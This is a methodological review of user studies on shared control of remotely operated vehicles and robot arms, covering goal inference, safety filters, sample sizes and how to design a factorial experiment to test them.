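Researchers know a simulated operator's goal exactly and can have the operator repeat a drive thousands of times under any delay, which makes simulation the best way to find rare failures early. But the test is circular if the simulated operator chooses its commands using the same noisy-rational model that the controller uses to infer the goal. A good result then shows only that the software works when its assumptions are true.

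Professionals can evaluate an interface before it is connected to a vehicle. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), 14 people with extensive experience of remote operation used Zoom to try an interface for giving commands to automated vehicles. A study like this can reveal confusing screens, but it cannot measure collisions or steering.

Driving simulators let people make mistakes at full speed that would be dangerous in a real vehicle, and researchers can repeat the same hazard for every participant. But participants usually feel no acceleration, and crashes have no physical consequences.

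Scale vehicles add a real camera, a real network and real wheel slip, but their braking is misleading because they stop in proportionally less distance than full-size cars. A tenth-scale car that brakes at 1.5 m/s², like KTH's, stops from 0.35 m/s in four centimetres, equivalent to 40 centimetres at full size. A full-size car at the corresponding speed of 3.5 m/s needs 1.2 metres even if it brakes at 5 m/s². A late command that is harmless in a scale car could therefore cause a collision in a full-size one.

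Tests with full-size vehicles are rare. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, list eight earlier studies with real vehicles. Only three of these report a sample size, and each had eight participants. In their own experiment, 18 people, mostly students, remotely drove a car-sized electric vehicle round a course of about 40 by 10 metres. They had to park between cones, make a tight turn, weave through obstacles and stop at a line. Each person drove one lap with a camera display, one with a laser scan of the surroundings, and one with both.

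| Average per lap | Cameras | Laser scan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1.53 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| Time | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Distance from the centre of the parking space | 152 cm | 187 cm | 145 cm |
| Workload (0–100) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |

The combined display was significantly faster and less demanding to use than the laser scan alone. Its only significant advantage over the cameras was a higher usability rating. Collision counts did not differ significantly, and the cameras had the lowest average, so the claim that the combined display "maximizes safety margins" is overstated.

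The number of collisions may be the more important result for shared autonomy. Even on a slow course with a nearly instant video link, people hit something more than once per lap. The vehicle had no safety filter, and a task like this could show the value of adding one.

### Two operators at KTH

Jiang and colleagues tested their second parking design with two people. Both had driving licences, but only one had used the system before. They steered a tenth-scale car into an empty bay of their choice from a control room, using a wheel, pedals and video from a forward-facing camera. The control room and the car were linked over 5G, and the guiding controller ran on the car.

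Each person practised until they felt comfortable, then drove under two conditions. In one, they could blend in as much automatic help as they liked, and in the other they steered without that help. The safety filter seems to have been active in both.

The researchers recorded three objective measures:

- how many times the filter corrected a command
- how much slower the person was than the fastest possible controller
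- how much weight the person gave to the automation

Both people parked safely in the bay they had chosen. Both were slower than a fully automatic run, and the newcomer driving without help was furthest from the fastest possible time. Afterwards, they rated the system from 1 to 7:

| | Intuitive | Felt safe | Felt in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Experienced user | 5 | 6 | 6 |

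The study demonstrates that the design can run on a real car over a real network, but not that the help works. Even if the help made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that both participants did better with it. Each participant gave only one set of ratings, so the ratings cannot be used to compare driving with and without help. The study also had no condition without the filter, so the number of collisions the filter prevented is unknown.

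The study also does not test the inference. The operators chose their own bays, which is realistic, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the controller inferred the correct bay. They call the results preliminary and planned further experiments to look for a statistically significant pattern in how people use the automation.

### Eighty-three racing drivers

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, reports a much stronger test of a safety filter. In it, 83 people drove in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. They drove as if they were in the car, with no added video delay, so the study did not test remote operation. The software also did not infer a goal.

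The researchers compared two filters that use the same estimate of danger. For a car in state $x$, $V(x)$ is the smallest future distance to the edge of the track or another car, assuming the best possible driving from now on. $Q(x,u)$ is the same quantity if the car first carries out command $u$. A last-resort filter does nothing until $V(x)$ falls to zero and then takes over completely. The smoother filter acts earlier and solves

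$$\min_u \|u-u^H\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(x,u) \ge \gamma V(x)$$

With the study's setting of $\gamma = 0.7$, one command may use at most 30% of the remaining margin. If the margin is two metres and the driver's command would reduce it to one, the filter looks for a similar command that leaves at least 1.4 metres. This is a control barrier function, but it doesn't need a formula for how the car moves. A neural network learned $Q$ from 12.8 million steps of simulated driving, which took more than three weeks.

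The safety guarantee holds only if the network is correct. When the researchers let the filter search all commands, its safety record was unsatisfactory, so they restricted the search to commands between the driver's own and those of a separately trained emergency driver.

The researchers assigned 29 people to the smoother filter, 29 to the last-resort filter and 25 to no filter, balancing the groups by driving and racing experience. Everybody first drove for five minutes without help. They then drove for ten minutes under their group's condition, having been told only that they might receive AI assistance. A final five minutes without help tested whether they had come to rely on it.

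| Second session | Smoother filter compared with no filter | Smoother filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All failures | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
| Confidence in driving safely | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
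| Sense of control | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Rated smoothness | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Lap time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The two filters differed mainly in how they felt to use. The smoother one intervened more often, for 30.3% of driving time against 19.7%, but changed the driver's input less, by an average of 0.184 against 0.305 on a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1. Frequent small corrections seem to disturb people less than less frequent large ones. A remote operator might react differently, because delayed video would make even a small correction harder to connect with its cause.

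The group without a filter also served as a placebo group by rating the imaginary assistant. The smoother filter received significantly higher ratings for trustworthiness and competence than the imaginary assistant, but the last-resort filter did not. Without a placebo group, the researchers could have mistaken general goodwill towards AI for trust in a particular filter.

The group without a filter got faster from session to session. Both filter groups were fastest with the filter and slowed down when they lost it, which could mean they had learned less. The differences were not significant, and five minutes is too short to tell.

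Some of the questionnaire results are also weak. The researchers used two oppositely worded statements for each topic and measured how consistently people answered them with Cronbach's alpha. It was 0.716 for sense of control, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, but only 0.175 for predictability. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, a Princeton summary of the study, d'Oleire Uquillas still lists predictability among the ratings that favoured the smoother filter.

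### Help and protection on robot arms

The Princeton study varied the filter but offered no help in reaching a goal, while *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* varied both the filter and the help. In virtual reality, ten people used a simulated robot arm to put three cubes into a basket without hitting the surrounding obstacles. The software ignored the obstacles, discouraged movement toward them, or enforced a barrier condition. Each version ran with and without blended automatic guidance, making six conditions.

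One group of participants preferred no help and no obstacle avoidance, while the other preferred automatic guidance with the barrier condition. Averaging their preferences would hide this split, and giving everyone a moderate amount of help might please neither group. Differences in workload between pairs of conditions were not statistically significant.

Guidance without the barrier condition tended to increase collisions, which fits the earlier argument that the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. Collisions were fewest with the barrier condition alone, which neither camp favoured. The study had only ten participants, so the researchers treat these patterns as trends.

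Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, studied how a person should share control of a robot arm with an AI model that had learned to carry out instructions but often failed. One rule for combining their commands let the person take over completely, one weighted the person and the model equally, and one gave the model more weight when both were moving in similar directions. Fourteen people did two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them did two more with a real arm. The study was single-blind, so participants did not know which rule was active, although they could probably feel when the arm moved by itself.

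| | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | | |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blend | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three rules significantly improved success over the person working alone, and nobody ranked working alone first. In simulation, the equal blend brought no improvement. Zhou and colleagues suspect that one task caused the high workload, because people had to keep pushing in the opposite direction to the model. The best rule therefore depended on the task, and a study with only one task could have picked the wrong rule.

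The result also depended on who ran the study. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, where SAPS was one of the rival methods, eight of 12 people ranked it last. The tasks were different, and researchers tend to spend more time tuning their own method than a competitor's. An independent comparison would be more convincing than either study.

### A mouse instead of a steering wheel

Studies of remote driving have concentrated on the operator's workstation. Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024), in *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, compared three ways of driving a tenth-scale car round a 30-metre track in Munich. Seven people with experience of remote operation either steered with a wheel and set the speed with buttons on it, or marked a path on a map with a mouse or touchscreen and then controlled only the speed.

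| Median | Steering wheel | Mouse and keyboard | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 80 s | 101 s | 111 s |
| Workload | 53.3 | 34.2 | Not stated |

All seven people must have been faster with the wheel than with the mouse, because the printed p-value for the difference in time, 0.01563, is the smallest that seven paired results can produce. Yet they generally liked the wheel least and the mouse most. Someone comparing the devices only by time would have chosen the wheel, even though it made the work hardest.

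The lower workload is less certain. Wolf and colleagues call the difference between wheel and mouse significant but report a p-value of 0.2033, which is not significant and may be a misprint. They also point out that the experts use a mouse every day and that all seven knew the track. The track was wide and had no unexpected obstacles, so the absence of collisions is unsurprising. Kuczma and colleagues list a later study from the same group with 45 participants and a scale vehicle.

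The results matter for goal inference because a marked path reveals much more about the destination than a few steering commands do. The controller therefore has less to infer when the operator has time to draw a path.

### Ten trucks at once

Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, studied a different kind of workload. Fifteen employees of the Swedish truck manufacturer Scania each looked after ten simulated trucks travelling between two depots. They had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and deal with five planned events:

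| Event | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Roadworks | Nothing |
| A puddle that the sensors cannot interpret | Drive the truck through it |
| A bathtub in the road | Let the truck cross the line at the side |
| A truck waiting near the loading dock | Drive it to the right bay |
| A sensor fault | Order a safe stop |

Several people missed alarms, and some were bored within the 90-minute session. The alarms weren't prioritized, so an operator busy with one truck couldn't easily tell whether another needed help more urgently. The narrow field of view made driving difficult, but operators did not find it hard to switch between watching, advising and driving.

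Participants had to say what they were thinking throughout. Their comments explain why they made certain choices, but talking to a researcher may have kept them more alert than they would be on a real shift. The study gives no error rates, so it shows which problems can occur but not how often. It also points to a gap in the parking studies, where operators give one car their full attention. An operator who has just switched from another truck may spend the first few seconds working out where they are, and a controller could mistake this hesitation for evidence about the goal.

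### How a good result can mislead

People improve with practice, so the last condition they try has an advantage. Researchers usually deal with this by varying the order between participants. This works only if practice carries over equally in both directions, which it did not in the study by Chaubey and colleagues. Starting with assistance slowed people down later, but starting without it did not. Using a separate group for each condition, as at Princeton, avoids the problem but requires many more people.

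Most studies assign participants their goals. Chaubey and colleagues displayed one goal at a time, so participants never had to choose or change their minds. This makes inference easier to test, but also easier to get right. Letting participants choose creates another problem, because most may want the same bay. If nine out of ten pick the broad bay, software that always guesses it will be right 90% of the time.

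If nobody records the operator's goal, researchers have to work it out from where the vehicle ends up. If the operator wants to reach one destination but the controller infers another and steers the vehicle there, the analysis will wrongly count the inference as correct. The operator should therefore record the goal before setting off, in a place the controller cannot read, and press a button if the goal changes.

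Filters also hide the operator's mistakes. Zero collisions with a filter could mean that the operator drove well or that the filter prevented 50 collisions. The number of corrections gives some indication, but it depends on the filter, so drivers with Princeton's smoother filter would look worse than those with the last-resort filter. A fairer test would apply one fixed safety calculation to the operator's original commands in every condition, including those without a filter. This works for one command at a time, but replaying a whole drive without the filter would be misleading, because the car would have moved differently and the operator would have reacted to that.

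Researchers can also lose the most important data when they exclude trials or measurements. In the barrier-function study, one version seemed fast partly because the completion times left out failed trials. Kuczma and colleagues removed 7.4% of their measurements as outliers so that "extreme, unrepresentative maneuvers" would not distort the results, but extreme manoeuvres may matter most in a safety test. Their collision averages fit 17, 17 and 16 laps instead of 18, so some laps seem to be missing from those too.

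The participants are often unlike the eventual operators. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) had 16 participants, all male students. It did separate beginners, who had recorded fewer than 20 robot demonstrations, from people who had recorded at least 50, which is useful because assistance that helps a beginner may hinder an expert.

### How many drives, and how many people?

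Suppose a car completes 60 independent trials without a collision. If the true probability of a collision is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest $p$ that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

After about 60 drives without a collision, the true collision rate could still be almost 5% at 95% confidence, or one collision in about 20 drives. Dividing 3 by the number of collision-free drives gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 collision-free drives, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes 2,995. If the 21 laps in the Munich study were all collision-free, the rate could be as high as about 13%.

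Drives by the same person are not fully independent, because a careful driver is careful every time. Suppose that six people make ten drives each and the correlation between one person's drives is 0.3. The 60 drives then carry about as much information as

$$\frac{60}{1 + (10-1) \times 0.3} \approx 16$$

independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 17%. More drives by the same people help less than new people do.

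For workload or time, the number of participants depends on the size of the effect. When each person tries both conditions, the effect size $d$ is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If help lowers workload by 8 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 16, $d$ is 0.5, which researchers conventionally call medium. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

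$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 31$$

people. An exact calculation, which allows for having to estimate the standard deviation, gives 34. The requirement changes quickly with the effect size:

| Effect size | Each person tries both conditions | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (small) | 199 people | 394 per group |
| 0.5 (medium) | 34 people | 64 per group |
| 0.8 (large) | 15 people | 26 per group |

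(With separate groups, $d$ is the difference divided by the spread between people, so the two columns do not describe exactly the same effect.)

With ten people, as in the barrier-function study, even a comparison of two conditions would reliably detect only effect sizes of about 1.0 or larger. Detecting an effect is harder still when comparing six conditions.

The same reasoning applies to the Princeton result. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smoother filter "does not compromise human agency" because sense of control did not differ significantly between the group that used it and the group without a filter. With 29 and 25 people in the groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least three-quarters of a standard deviation, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The study could easily have missed a moderate drop in people's sense of control.

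*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared shared control of a telepresence robot with a system in which people switched between manual and automatic driving. According to its title, the outcomes were similar. To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a difference that large.

### Varying inference, filtering and delay separately

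None of these studies shows how much goal inference contributes to the safety or ease of remote driving. An experiment could find out by switching three things on and off independently, which gives eight combinations:

| Factor | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The belief stays at 50% for each bay | The belief changes with the operator's steering |
| Safety filter | Records what it would have done | Corrects unsafe commands |
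| Total delay | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |

The same method of assistance should run in all eight conditions, so that only its belief about the operator's goal differs. If inference were compared with no assistance, any benefit might come from the assistance rather than the inference. A few extra drives in which the controller receives the true goal would show how much a perfect inference method could achieve.

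A tenth-scale car among foam obstacles would be suitable, since half the conditions have no active filter. The controller should run on board. Researchers would need to measure the actual command and video delays, because the equipment adds to the delays they set.

Forty people would be a practical number. It exceeds the 34 needed to detect a medium effect and divides evenly among eight orders, arranged so that every condition follows every other equally often. Each person could make four drives per condition, two to a bay named on a card and two to a bay they choose and record on a tablet that isn't connected to the controller. One unassisted drive at the beginning and one at the end would give some indication of learning and reliance.

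Each factor's overall effect comes from comparing four conditions with the other four. For example, inference should raise the belief in the recorded goal early enough to help, and should reduce time or workload. The filter should reduce collisions whether the belief is right or wrong.

A study needs more people to test whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether delay reduces the benefit of inference. If random variation is similar in all eight conditions, the estimate of such a difference has twice the standard deviation of the estimate of an overall effect. Detecting a difference of the same size therefore takes about four times as many people, or 128 instead of 34. Forty people would be enough only if delay changed the benefit greatly.

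The experiment should also include separate drives in which the operator gets a signal to switch bays or pull over for an ambulance. Mixing these with the ordinary drives would make both results harder to interpret, because a controller that adapts quickly to a new goal may also assign a lower probability to a goal that hasn't changed.

A smaller trial with a full-size vehicle could follow, with the filter active throughout and a person on board who can brake. It could test whether goal inference still helps with real stopping distances. The filter's corrections would measure safety better than collisions, which should by then be too rare to be informative.
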